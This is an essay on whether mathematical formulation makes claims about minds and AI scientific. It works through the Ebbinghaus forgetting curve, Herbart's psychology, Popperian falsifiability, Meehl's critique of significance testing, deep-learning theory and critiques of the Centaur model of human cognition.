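# Does formal mathematics make claims about minds and AI capabilities scientific?

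## Mathematical models and what links them to the world

A mathematical model is a set of equations, or another formal system, that people study to learn about something else. Physicists and economists have long used such models, and researchers who study minds and artificial intelligence (AI) now use them too. Neuroscientists have proposed a formula for the amount of consciousness in a physical system. Engineers estimate how well a language model will perform from the computing power they plan to use to train it, and forecasters use curves to predict when AI will be as capable as human experts. Claims in this form look more exact than claims in ordinary words, and many people therefore consider them more scientific. Whether these claims are more scientific depends on what the mathematics contributes and what has to come from measurement and testing.

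The forgetting curve, one of the oldest formulas in experimental psychology, is small enough to take apart completely.

### The forgetting curve

In 1879 and 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised series of meaningless syllables, waited, and memorised them again. *Memory* (1885) describes 163 of these double tests, with Ebbinghaus as the only subject. In most of them he learned eight series of 13 syllables until he could recite each twice without error, then relearned them to the same standard between 20 minutes and 31 days later. He measured memory by how much work the earlier learning saved. If a list took 1,000 seconds to learn and 600 to relearn, the saving was 40 per cent.

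Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dutch-sounding syllables. Dros, aged 22, was the only subject. He spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists, with nine or ten lists for each interval between learning and relearning. On average, he needed 30.8 repetitions to learn a row of 13 syllables and 16.3 to relearn it after 20 minutes, a saving of 47 per cent. After 31 days the saving was 4 per cent.

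Two formulas are natural candidates for a curve that falls and then flattens. In both, Q is the saving, as a proportion, and t is the time since learning. The exponential function is Q = A·e^(−bt), where e is about 2.718. If forgetting follows this function, memory loses the same fraction of what remains in every equal stretch of time, as a radioactive sample does. If it follows the power function, Q = A·(1 + t)^(−b), the fraction lost per hour shrinks as the memory ages.

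Both formulas need values for A and b before they can yield a number. These are free parameters, which the modeller sets by fitting the model to data. The usual method, least squares, picks the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between formula and data. For Ebbinghaus's seven savings, fitting the exponential with time in days gives A = 0.40 and b = 0.03. Murre and Dros fitted the power function with time in seconds and obtained A = 1.40 and b = 0.13. For Dros's savings, the fitted values are 0.38 and 0.175 for the exponential, and 1.56 and 0.167 for the power function. The table compares the savings from each formula with the measured ones, in per cent.

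| Interval | Measured, 1879–80 | Exponential | Power | Measured, 2011–12 | Exponential | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58 | 40 | 56 | 47 | 38 | 48 |
| 1 hour | 44 | 40 | 48 | 37 | 38 | 40 |
| 9 hours | 36 | 40 | 36 | 28 | 36 | 28 |
| 1 day | 34 | 39 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 23 |
| 2 days | 28 | 38 | 29 | 23 | 27 | 21 |
| 6 days | 25 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| 31 days | 21 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 13 |

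On the older figures the power function fits much better than the exponential. Its squared errors add up to 0.003, while those of the exponential add up to 0.058, about twenty times as much. Measuring fit by the share of variance explained, which Murre and Dros also report, could hide this difference. By their calculation the power function scores 99.7 per cent, and the exponential would still score 94 per cent even though it misses the first saving by 18 points. On Dros's figures the two formulas fit almost equally well, with errors of 0.016 and 0.019, so the averages in the table do not support Murre and Dros's statement that a single exponential did far worse for every subject they examined.

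Dros also saved more after a day than after nine hours, which no steadily falling curve can reproduce. A modeller can usually repair such a misfit by adding a parameter. Murre and Dros tried a power function with a constant "boost" from the first day onward, which might represent the effect of a night's sleep. This reduced the average error over four subjects (the two in the table and two from a 1991 German replication) from 0.0093 to 0.0063. But adding parameters limits what a good fit can show. A polynomial with seven parameters passes exactly through any seven points at different times, so its perfect fit would carry no information about memory.

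### Structure and construal

Both functions are mathematically sound. The exponential solves the equation dQ/dt = −bQ, and the power function solves dQ/dt = −bQ/(1 + t). Whatever the constants, a decaying exponential eventually drops below any power function of this kind, and the two curves cannot coincide over any interval of time. These are theorems, so no experiment could overturn them. At most one of the functions can therefore describe the course of forgetting exactly, and the mathematics does not determine which one, or whether either does.

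The philosopher Michael Weisberg (2016), in *Modeling*, divides a model into two parts. The model structure is the equations or formal system. The construal is the modeller's statement of what each part of the structure stands for and how closely the two must match. In Weisberg's example, an exponential growth function could describe a population or a nuclear chain reaction, and the modeller's construal determines which. Andrews (2021) gives a historical example in *The math is not the territory*. In 1910 Alfred Lotka published a pair of equations for the concentrations of reacting chemicals. In 1926 Vito Volterra used formally equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish had multiplied in the Adriatic while the First World War kept fishing boats in port. Evidence for one use of the equations did not support the other.

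The forgetting curve also needs a construal, including a scope, which is Weisberg's term for which features of the structure to take seriously. With the parameters above, the power function gives a saving of 140 per cent at the moment learning ends, and more than 100 per cent for the next twelve seconds. A saving above 100 per cent is impossible, so the construal has to exclude those seconds. Ebbinghaus's own formula, which is more complicated and uses the logarithm of time, avoids the problem by measuring time from one minute before the end of learning.

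A modeller must also say whether the curve describes single memories or an average over many. Each saving in the table is an average over many syllables, some of which the subject had learned much better than others. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, point out that each item could be forgotten all at once, at its own moment, and the average could still follow any of the usual smooth curves. A power function may therefore describe the average even if no single memory fades that way.

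How closely a model must match the world depends on its purpose. Ebbinghaus offered his formula only as "a shorthand statement of the above results". *A technical explanation of FSRS*, by Expertium, describes an algorithm that schedules flashcard reviews. The algorithm's developers replaced an exponential curve with a power function because it fitted their data better. Whether anything in the brain follows a power function hardly matters for timing the next review, but it matters a great deal for a theory of memory.

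### Fitting and predicting

All the comparisons so far measure fit, which is agreement with the same data that set the parameters. An out-of-sample prediction concerns data that nobody used to build or fit the model. The table's last row can test one if it is left out of the fit. When fitted only to the savings Ebbinghaus recorded up to six days, the power function predicts 20 per cent for day 31, and the exponential predicts about 0.5 per cent. The measured saving was 21 per cent. The exponential gave 16 per cent in the table only because it was fitted to the day-31 figure too. This test is still easier than a true forecast, because psychologists adopted the power function after seeing many curves of this shape, including this one.

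The same exercise with Dros's data gives the opposite result, with the exponential function coming closer than the power function. From the first six savings, the exponential gives a saving of nearly zero for day 31 and the power function gives 16 per cent. The measured saving was 4 per cent.

But that 4 per cent depends on how the saving is calculated. It counts repetitions, and in seconds the saving was 9 per cent. Dros had also learned all the 31-day lists near the start of the experiment, and the time needed to learn a list rose by 2.67 seconds a day, perhaps because of fatigue or interference from earlier lists. Murre and Dros calculate that the saving would have been 13.7 per cent without this drift, and the power function comes closer to that figure. Their correction assumes that the drift was steady and unrelated to forgetting. This is an auxiliary assumption, an extra premise needed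 to get from a theory to something observable. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in an auxiliary assumption, and the failure alone does not show which.

Larger bodies of data have not settled which formula best describes forgetting. In *On the Form of Forgetting* (1991), Wixted and Ebbesen found that a power function fit better than the exponential and four other curves in three experiments, two with people and one with pigeons. Rubin and Wenzel fitted 105 formulas to 210 published data sets and were left with four, including the power function, that they could hardly tell apart. In *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels* (2024), Radvansky, Parra and Doolen compared five formulas, not including the simple exponential, on 916 data sets. A logarithmic curve was the best fit most often and the power function least often.

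More curve-fitting may not help much, because rival formulas can give very similar predictions at the delays experimenters happen to choose. In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung calculated which delays to use. Before testing each participant, they selected the three delays between 1 and 40 seconds that were likely to best distinguish the power function, the exponential and a third rival, the hyperbolic function. They ran the experiment four times, with five participants each time. In two runs, the power function ended with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.996. The other two runs could not rule out any of the three functions. The method comes close to what philosophers call a severe test, one that a claim would very probably fail if it were false. However, the results hold for delays of seconds, and applying them to a month would require a further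 assumption.

### Theorems and empirical claims

Psychologists care about savings because they hope to learn from them about something nobody can observe directly, the strength of a memory. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove a theorem about that link. Suppose that strength grows at a constant rate r while a person studies. A list that takes L seconds to learn then reaches strength rL. After a delay t only a fraction f(t) of this is left, and the person must study for a further L_t seconds to make up the rest:

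rL = rL·f(t) + rL_t

Dividing by r and rearranging gives (L − L_t)/L = f(t). The left side is the saving, so the saving equals the fraction of the memory that has survived, however strong the memory was at the start and whatever form forgetting takes.

The proof is valid regardless of how people actually learn. It shows that if memory strength grows in proportion to study time, savings measure the strength that remains. The assumption about growth is empirical and could be false. For example, learning might slow down as a list nears mastery. Savings might then still rank memories correctly, but a drop from 40 to 30 per cent need not mean the same loss of strength as a drop from 30 to 20.

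Murre and Chessa check the premise against another experiment, in which Ebbinghaus read lists a fixed number of times, from 0 to 64, and learned them fully the next day. If learning is linear, each second of reading on the first day should save 0.337 seconds on the second, because the saving after 24 hours in the forgetting experiment was 33.7 per cent. Unread lists took 1,270 seconds to learn, and one reading took about 40.2 seconds, so the prediction has no free parameters. The predicted learning time after eight readings is 1,162 seconds, and the measured time was 1,167. After 64 readings, the predicted time is 403 seconds, and the measured time was 454.

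Murre and Chessa report that the prediction explains 99.75 per cent of the variance. That figure makes the prediction look somewhat better than it is. They also find that a slightly shorter reading time cuts the squared error by three quarters but leaves the percentage unchanged, so the percentage reflects how close the data are to a straight line, not whether the predicted slope is right. Still, the relearning times do fall on a nearly straight line, as linear learning requires, and the algebra did not guarantee that they would.

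### Four views

Psychologists who study forgetting broadly agree on what to record, and a test takes seconds or weeks. Claims about consciousness or the future of AI can involve far more elaborate mathematics, with much less agreement about what to measure. Does the mathematical form of such claims make them scientific, and if not, what would?

One answer is that the study of minds becomes a science when researchers state its claims as exact laws and quantities. A rival view is that a claim becomes scientific only through tests it could fail. Defenders of some very general theories reply that a formal framework is more like a language than a claim, so only the specific theories people build within it need testing. Theorists of measurement hold that researchers must first show that a property has the structure of a quantity, because until then equations about it have no definite meaning.

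## The case that mathematics is what makes the study of minds a science

In 1786 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote in *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* that a doctrine of nature contains only as much science in the proper sense as it contains mathematics. He held that the basic laws of a real science are necessary, and that no number of observations can show that a law is necessary, so measurement was not enough. For particular kinds of things, such as moving bodies, he thought these laws had to come through mathematics, because a mathematician can construct an object in the imagination, such as a triangle, and prove what must be true of it. Kant thought physics met this standard, but chemistry as he knew it was only a set of rules learned from experience. He thought psychology was even further from the standard and would never meet it.

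Kant's main reason was that thoughts and feelings occur in time but not in space. Time has one dimension, and the mathematics of a single line is much more limited than the rest of geometry. He also doubted that psychologists could experiment. An observer can distinguish the parts of an experience in thought but cannot separate and recombine them at will, as a chemist does with substances. Nor can an observer do this with other people's minds, and observing one's own state of mind changes it.

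### Herbart's equations for ideas

Johann Friedrich Herbart, who took over Kant's old chair at Königsberg in 1809, tried to supply the missing mathematics. In his system, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Friedrich Herbart* (2015), every idea has a strength, and opposed ideas weaken each other much as opposed forces do. Strength gives inner life a second quantity besides time, so there is something to calculate.

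Herbart considered two completely opposed ideas with strengths a and b, where a is the larger. He assumed that the mind suppresses as little as it can, so the total loss is b, because losing all of the weaker idea would leave the stronger one free. He also assumed that the two ideas share this loss in inverse proportion to their strengths. The stronger idea therefore loses b²/(a + b) and the weaker loses ab/(a + b). With strengths of 3 and 2, the losses are 0.8 and 1.2, which leaves 2.2 and 0.8. The weaker idea always keeps b²/(a + b), which is never zero, so one idea cannot drive another completely out of the mind.

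Two ideas together can drive out a third. If its strength is c, the total loss is b + c, and the same sharing rule leaves the third idea with

c − ab(b + c)/(ab + ac + bc)

This falls to zero when c = b√(a/(a + b)). For strengths of 3 and 2 the threshold is about 1.55, and any third idea weaker than that disappears from consciousness. Herbart used the result to explain why, at any moment, people are aware of only a tiny part of what they know. He derived the threshold algebraically from two assumptions that don't include one, which is the kind of gain that defenders of mathematical psychology still have in mind.

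### Pizzas and specifications

Few scientists now share Kant's demand that laws be necessary, so the modern argument for mathematics rests on what happens to a theory when someone writes it down formally. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin (2021), in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science*, make the argument with a choice between two 12-inch pizzas and one 18-inch pizza for the same price. The 18-inch pizza is more food, although two pizzas sound like more than one and 24 inches sound like more than 18. The area of N round pizzas of radius R is NπR², which gives about 254 square inches for the large pizza and about 226 for the two small ones.

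The customer who picked the two small pizzas also had a model, in which the amount of food goes up with the number of pizzas or with their width. The model was wrong, but the error was easy to miss because the customer never had to state the model. Writing the better model as a formula also exposes its premises. The formula treats the amount of food as an area, which is right only if the pizzas are equally thick. The large pizza has exactly an eighth more area, so if the small ones are more than an eighth thicker, they contain more food. The large pizza's advantage grows if the diner leaves an inch of crust all round, since the diner then eats about 201 square inches of the large pizza or 157 of the two small ones. Two people who still disagree can identify the premise they disagree about and check it by measuring the pizzas.

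Guest and Martin describe this kind of work as a path through several levels, starting with a framework, which is a set of concepts for building theories. Researchers use these concepts to build a theory of what causes or explains what. A specification is a formal statement of the theory, and an implementation is a version of the specification that runs, usually a computer program. Researchers use the program to generate hypotheses, which they compare with data. For the forgetting curve, the framework might be the idea that memories have strengths, and the theory might be that a memory loses the same fraction of its strength every hour. The exponential function is then the specification, the fitting program is the implementation, and a predicted saving for day 31 is the hypothesis.

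Each level constrains the one below it. When data and hypothesis disagree, the researcher can work back up the levels to check whether the mistake is in the program, the equation or the theory. Guest and Martin complain that psychologists often go straight from a loose framework to a hypothesis and an experiment. If the experiment fails, nobody can say which theory the result counts against, because nobody had stated one.

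The pizza example supports this argument better than most examples from psychology would, because everyone accepts that area is a fair measure of pizza and knows how to measure it. Writing an equation for the strength of a memory makes the premises just as explicit, but there is no comparable way to measure that strength and settle the dispute.

### Theory before the experiment

Problems with a formal theory can also show up before anyone collects data. This is the main point of *Theory Before the Test* (van Rooij and Baggio, 2021). Van Rooij and Baggio think psychologists focus too much on effects. In the Stroop effect, for example, people take longer to name the colour of the word "red" written in green than to name the colour of a green patch. Such an effect needs an explanation but doesn't provide one. They think psychology mainly has to explain capacities such as memory, language and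 planning. They compare building theories from collected effects to writing novels by collecting sentences from random strings of letters.

Their alternative is to begin by defining a capacity as a function, a rule that assigns an output to every input. The function does not have to involve quantities. For the capacity to revise one's beliefs, the input could be a network of propositions that support or contradict each other, plus a piece of unwelcome news, and the output could be a new judgement of which propositions are true. So the mathematics in this version of the view includes logic, and it can describe much that neither Kant's geometry nor Herbart's strengths could.

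Once researchers know which function a person computes, effects such as response times can help show how the person computes it. Two people may both be able to multiply, one by long multiplication and the other by repeated addition. They give the same answers, but repeated addition takes about twice as long for 24 × N as for 12 × N, while the time for long multiplication depends on the number of digits. Because the two procedures imply different times, researchers know to look at response times to tell which one a person uses.

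Van Rooij and Baggio's longest example is a hypothetical theory of foraging. An animal leaves home, visits a set of sites that each hold some food, and returns. The theory is that the animal finds an order of visits in which the food is worth at least the cost of the travel. Because the animal visits every site, the total amount of food is the same in any order, so the task is to find a round trip that costs no more than a given amount, which is the travelling-salesperson problem. Five sites can be visited in 120 orders, and 20 sites in about 2.4 quintillion. Some methods are faster than trying every order, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays within a fixed power of the number of sites in every case. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Van Rooij and Baggio conclude that no animal has this capacity as stated. They overstate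 slightly when they write that all algorithms for the problem need exponential time, since nobody has proved that.

The theorist can now repair the theory. Perhaps the animal copes with at most five sites. Or perhaps it copes with many, provided that each site holds at least as much food as the animal uses on the most demanding leg, plus that amount divided by the number of sites. With four sites and a most demanding leg that uses 10 units of food, every site must hold at least 12.5. The food then adds up to at least 50, and a round trip of five legs cannot use more than 50. The problem is easy because any order works, which leaves the animal nothing to plan. The two repairs predict that foraging should break down under different conditions (with a sixth site, or with poorer sites), and an experiment could compare them. The original verbal theory yielded neither prediction.

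A third repair shows how much depends on the details of the formalisation. The theory allows travel between any two places to take any amount of effort. If a detour never takes less effort than the direct route, as with distances over open ground, a fast method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a round trip at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. An animal with food to spare could manage with a route like that. The impossibility result applied to one formalisation of the theory, and a theorist who stopped there would have rejected a reasonable idea.

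### A mechanics of learning

Artificial neural networks might seem better suited to this programme than brains are. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights step by step to reduce an error score, the loss. Researchers know the exact rule for each step because engineers wrote it. They can record every weight, stop the training, change one part and run it again, which is what Kant thought nobody could do with a mind. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argued that a mathematical theory of this process is on its way. They call it learning mechanics, and they want it to be as quantitative as physics and also "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops working.

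Part of their evidence comes from simplified networks whose training researchers can solve with pen and paper. If one removes every non-linear step from a network and chooses the starting weights suitably, the equations show that it learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Realistic networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Other results come from imagining networks of infinite width, as physicists derive the gas law by imagining infinitely many particles. Depending on how one scales the weights, such a network either learns while its internal workings hardly change or develops new internal features. Networks of ordinary size show the same two behaviours. In one experiment, changing a single multiplier on the output switched a network only 200 units wide from one behaviour to the other.

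This theory helps engineers choose the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step and normally has to be found by trial and error. With the scaling based on the infinite-width analysis, the best learning rate stays almost the same as the network gets wider, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at the widths people use.

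They also point to simple regularities that researchers have found by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power. Another concerns sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss around the current weights, and here the mathematics is short enough to follow. Suppose there is one weight, θ, and the loss near its minimum is ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The slope is λθ, so a training step replaces θ with

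θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

As long as the curvature λ is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step moves the weight closer to the minimum. Above 2/η, each step overshoots and leaves the weight further away than before. With a learning rate of 0.01 the limit is 200, and at a curvature of 210 the error grows by 10 per cent per step.

For the paper, Jeremy Cohen and others trained three kinds of network on small images with various learning rates, η. In each case the sharpness climbed to about 2/η and stayed there, although one would expect training either to stay well below that limit or to blow up. Researchers later explained why training doesn't blow up: the loss is not a perfect parabola, and overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. This is good evidence for the programme, because 2/η comes from the algebra and was not fitted to the curves. But nobody has explained why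 the sharpness climbs in the first place in realistic networks. The fullest account also assumes that every training step uses the whole data set, and researchers have only partly extended it to the noisier methods in common use.

The last part of the evidence is that very different systems behave alike. For example, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If the design hardly matters, a simple theory may cover many systems. Networks also seem to develop similar internal representations, though the degree of similarity depends heavily on the measure used.

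All this supports a claim about the future, and Simon and colleagues list much that is still missing. They consider predicting scaling-law exponents from first principles a decisive test for any theory of scaling, and no theory yet passes it across realistic settings. They also compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, and place the two at opposite ends of the field. They doubt that mathematics can easily express functions that are meaningful to people, and invite anyone who disagrees to write down a formula that tells dogs from cats. So even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, claims about what an AI system wants or understands might still have to be made in ordinary words.

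### Exact and wrong

The main objection to this view is that a false or empty claim can be as precise as a true one. Herbart's psychology is the standard example. In his theory, opposed ideas share their loss in inverse proportion to their strengths. If they shared it equally instead, the threshold for a third idea would be half the strength of the weaker of the first two. With strengths of 3 and 2, the threshold would be 1 instead of 1.55, so a third idea of strength 1.2 would stay conscious under the equal rule but vanish under Herbart's. The algebra is correct under both rules. Choosing between them would require measuring the strengths, and Dzhafarov and Colonius note that Herbart did not think it imperative to be able to do so. He believed that psychologists could use calculation but not experiments.

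The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Herbart's mathematics of the mind a dead end, although it also mentions recent authors who think experiments support it. Leary (2000), in *Johann Friedrich Herbart*, describes Herbart's psychology as largely conjectural but credits it with inspiring later researchers to make the field quantitative and experimental. One of those it encouraged was Gustav Fechner, who set out to measure sensations.

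Herbart's lecture *Possibility and Necessity of Applying Mathematics in Psychology* answers the objection that we cannot calculate what we cannot measure. He replied that scientists calculate from guesses all the time. Newton worked out whether a force that weakens with the square of the distance would keep the moon in its orbit, and if it had not, he could have tried the cube. Herbart added that even crude figures help, as when early astronomers tried to find the distance of the sun from the moment when the moon is half lit. They could not time it accurately, but they did learn that the sun is several times as far away as the moon. Herbart thought that without calculation, philosophers were left with talk that each listener interprets differently, and their disputes multiplied.

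Modern defenders argue more sharply that a vague claim cannot even turn out to be false. The forgetting data partly support them. "Memories fade quickly at first and then more slowly" fits the exponential function and the power function equally well, and only the fitted formulas gave predictions for day 31 that could distinguish the two. But plain words are sometimes exact enough to test. "Nothing is left after a month" contains no equation, yet Ebbinghaus's saving of 21 per cent refutes it for his lists. Mathematics matters most when a theory has several interacting parts and nobody can work out their consequences unaided, as with three competing ideas or a round trip to 20 sites.

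The reply also assumes that someone will eventually make the comparison. Newton could check his calculation because astronomers had already measured the moon's orbit. Herbart agreed that a theory remains "a castle in the air" until its author has developed it far enough to compare with experience, but he gave no procedure for finding the strength of a single idea.

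## The case that only tests a claim could fail make it scientific

Herbart's algebra was sound, but he had no way of finding out whether his theory was wrong. The Viennese philosopher Karl Popper would have called the theory unscientific for that reason alone. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he called a theory scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He argued that one counterexample can refute a general law, although no number of successes can prove it.

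Popper traced the idea to 1919, when he compared Einstein's physics with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He later imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life to save the child. A Freudian could attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, and an Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority. Freud's and Adler's followers saw this as a strength, but Popper thought a theory compatible with everything people might do gives no reason to expect one thing rather than another. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that starlight grazing the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), twice the value derived from Newton's. Astronomers could measure the bending during the solar eclipse of May 1919, and a clearly different figure would have counted against Einstein's theory.

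On this view, mathematics helps because an exact claim usually rules out more observations than a vague one. Popper compared the claim that planets move in circles with the claim that they move in ellipses. Any three positions that are not in a straight line fit some circle, so the fourth position is the first real test. An ellipse has two more free parameters, so the first real test may not come until the sixth position. Theorems of pure mathematics rule out no observations, so Popper placed them outside empirical science, though he did not consider them worthless.

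### Who takes the blame for a failure

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already described the main difficulty in 1906. A physicist never tests one hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments and conditions. In 1919, measurements from one of the telescopes at Sobral in Brazil showed starlight bending by about 0.9 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian value. The astronomers set this result aside because they thought the sun's heat had spoiled the focus. They relied on two other telescopes, which gave 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds.

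Psychologists have even more room for such moves. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people play a game worse after drinking coffee. Many people would still believe that coffee makes them alert, and would conclude that the game measured alertness poorly because coffee also makes some players jittery.

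The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists protect their main ideas in this way, and asked when they are entitled to. In 1970 he proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its supporters keep a "hard core" and adjust a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures after the event. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and assumed an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. When Mercury also strayed, they assumed another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist.

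Lakatos's standard works best in hindsight. For single tests, the American philosopher Deborah Mayo proposes a standard of severity, which also applies to excuses for failed predictions. The excuse about the Sobral telescope eventually did fairly well when astronomers remeasured its plates with modern equipment in 1979 and got about 1.55 arcseconds. Mayo's standard also limits what a success supports. The eclipse measurements could distinguish a bending of 1.75 arcseconds from half that, but not Einstein's theory from a rival that implied the same bending. Popper held that surviving tests never gives a reason to think a theory is true. Mayo thinks it can, but only for the part of the theory that the test could have shown to be wrong.

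### Why better data can make a test easier

Most psychological theories imply only that one group will score higher than another, not a specific number like 1.75. Researchers then check whether the observed difference is statistically significant, which usually means that a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real difference. As a result, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) pointed out in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, better measurement usually makes a psychological theory's test easier to pass, whereas in physics it makes the test harder.

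Two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota, with 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found statistically significant relationships in 91 per cent of the pairs of variables. A perfectly sensitive study would always find some difference, so a theory with no merit would correctly predict which group had the higher average half the time. Meehl compared this to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

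Suppose the true difference between two groups is a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), and a worthless theory is equally likely to predict either direction. The theory has about a 7 per cent chance of a significant result in its favour with 50 people in each group, and a 50 per cent chance with 5,000 in each.

Suppose a theory implies a saving of exactly 40 per cent, where anything from 0 to 100 was possible. If researchers can measure savings to within 10 points either way, a number picked at random would pass about one time in five, falling to about one time in 50 if they can measure to within one point. For Ebbinghaus's rereading, linear learning likewise implied an exact learning time for each number of readings, whereas a weaker theory would have implied only that rereading saves time.

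Meehl's argument is strongest for studies that compare existing groups. He thought it also applied to randomised experiments, though he expected smaller differences there. Psychologists can also avoid part of the problem without an exact theory. In *Rationality in Psychological Research* (1985), Serlin and Lapsley proposed that researchers say in advance how close a result must be to the predicted value. A researcher who predicts only a direction could name the smallest difference that would count. If that minimum is a fifth of a standard deviation and the true difference is a tenth, collecting more data no longer helps the theory.

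This would not stop researchers from explaining failures away. Meehl complained that ingenious experiments tend to rest on doubtful auxiliary assumptions, which give researchers plausible "outs" when a prediction fails. A clever investigator can test the doubtful assumption in the next experiment, which relies on another doubtful assumption, and publish for years without refuting or supporting anything.

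### What a good fit leaves out

A formula with free parameters yields exact numbers only after someone has fitted it to data. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that readers learn little from a close fit unless they also know which results the theory could not have fitted. Readers also need to know how variable the data are, since noisy data may not rule those results out, and how likely other results were in advance, since a theory may fit every result that anyone considered plausible. For example, a power function with a positive exponent b cannot fit savings that rise steadily with time. But nobody expected savings to rise, so their fall is hardly evidence for a power function in particular.

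Roberts and Pashler wrote that they knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's account of planetary orbits. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler said that Kepler had done what they recommend. An ellipse has free parameters, but it was clear which observations it excluded, and the planets might plausibly have been in the places it ruled out. They rejected the three examples from psychology as flawed. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, likewise calls a test strong only if the theory might plausibly have failed it.

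### Centaur

Few models of behaviour are more flexible than Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on 160 psychological experiments written out in words, covering 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

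Binz and colleagues left a tenth of the participants in each experiment out of the training data, then had Centaur predict their choices one at a time from the preceding text. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability Centaur gave the participant's actual choice, so lower is better. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64 per cent. The cognitive models that psychologists had built for particular tasks averaged 0.56, equivalent to 57 per cent. Centaur scored better than these models in all but one experiment. The team also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data.

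| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The three-option task was new, although the training data included similar tasks with more options. In the last two rows, the comparison matters as much as the score. Choosing at random among three options scores 1.10, so the cognitive model's 0.98 was only slightly better than chance and made a weak comparison. The reasoning questions came from a law school admission test whose questions normally have five answers. If the experiment kept that format, guessing would score about 1.61. Centaur did better than Llama on these questions, but not clearly better than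 chance.

These were out-of-sample predictions, and they could have been wrong. With nearly a million held-out responses, chance cannot plausibly explain Centaur's lead over the cognitive models. Roberts and Pashler's other two questions are harder to answer in Centaur's favour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) notes that the method requires only a pre-trained language model, a way of putting experiments into words, and further training on the results. None of these requirements restricts how a mind might work, so the method could presumably also model quite different creatures if their choices had any pattern.

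Binz and colleagues did look for something Centaur could not do. In one game, people had to predict the moves of either a human or an artificial player. Centaur correctly predicted 64 per cent of the human moves and 35 per cent of the artificial ones, and the original participants had also been better at predicting the human moves. This is evidence about the finished model, but it does not show that the training method would have failed on data from non-human players.

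A large model trained on millions of choices was also fairly likely to predict further choices in the same experiments well. Its lead over the cognitive models might come from habits that have little to do with the task, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice or switch away from it. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that on some tasks Centaur predicted better than the cognitive models even when the text left out the task itself. On other tasks, it did worse than those models once the earlier choices were removed.

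In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, or replaced them with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's actual choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. In a third version, they kept only the letters that participants had chosen, and Centaur still did better than the cognitive models on two of the four.

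The order to output J is a weaker test than it looks, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what people do, and the text still showed a participant pressing other keys. A human observer would probably trust that record over the order too. The version with only letters is more damaging. People do have habits of repeating and switching, and a model may use them, but if those habits are enough to outdo the cognitive models, outdoing them is not a severe test of whether Centaur captures how people handle the task. Still, Centaur scored better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does make some use of the task.

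Testing on new participants cannot settle this, because they have the same habits. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026), Ding compares the problem to a student whose tricks for guessing exam answers go unnoticed as long as the exam allows them. Christopher Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof. Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no reply by publication.

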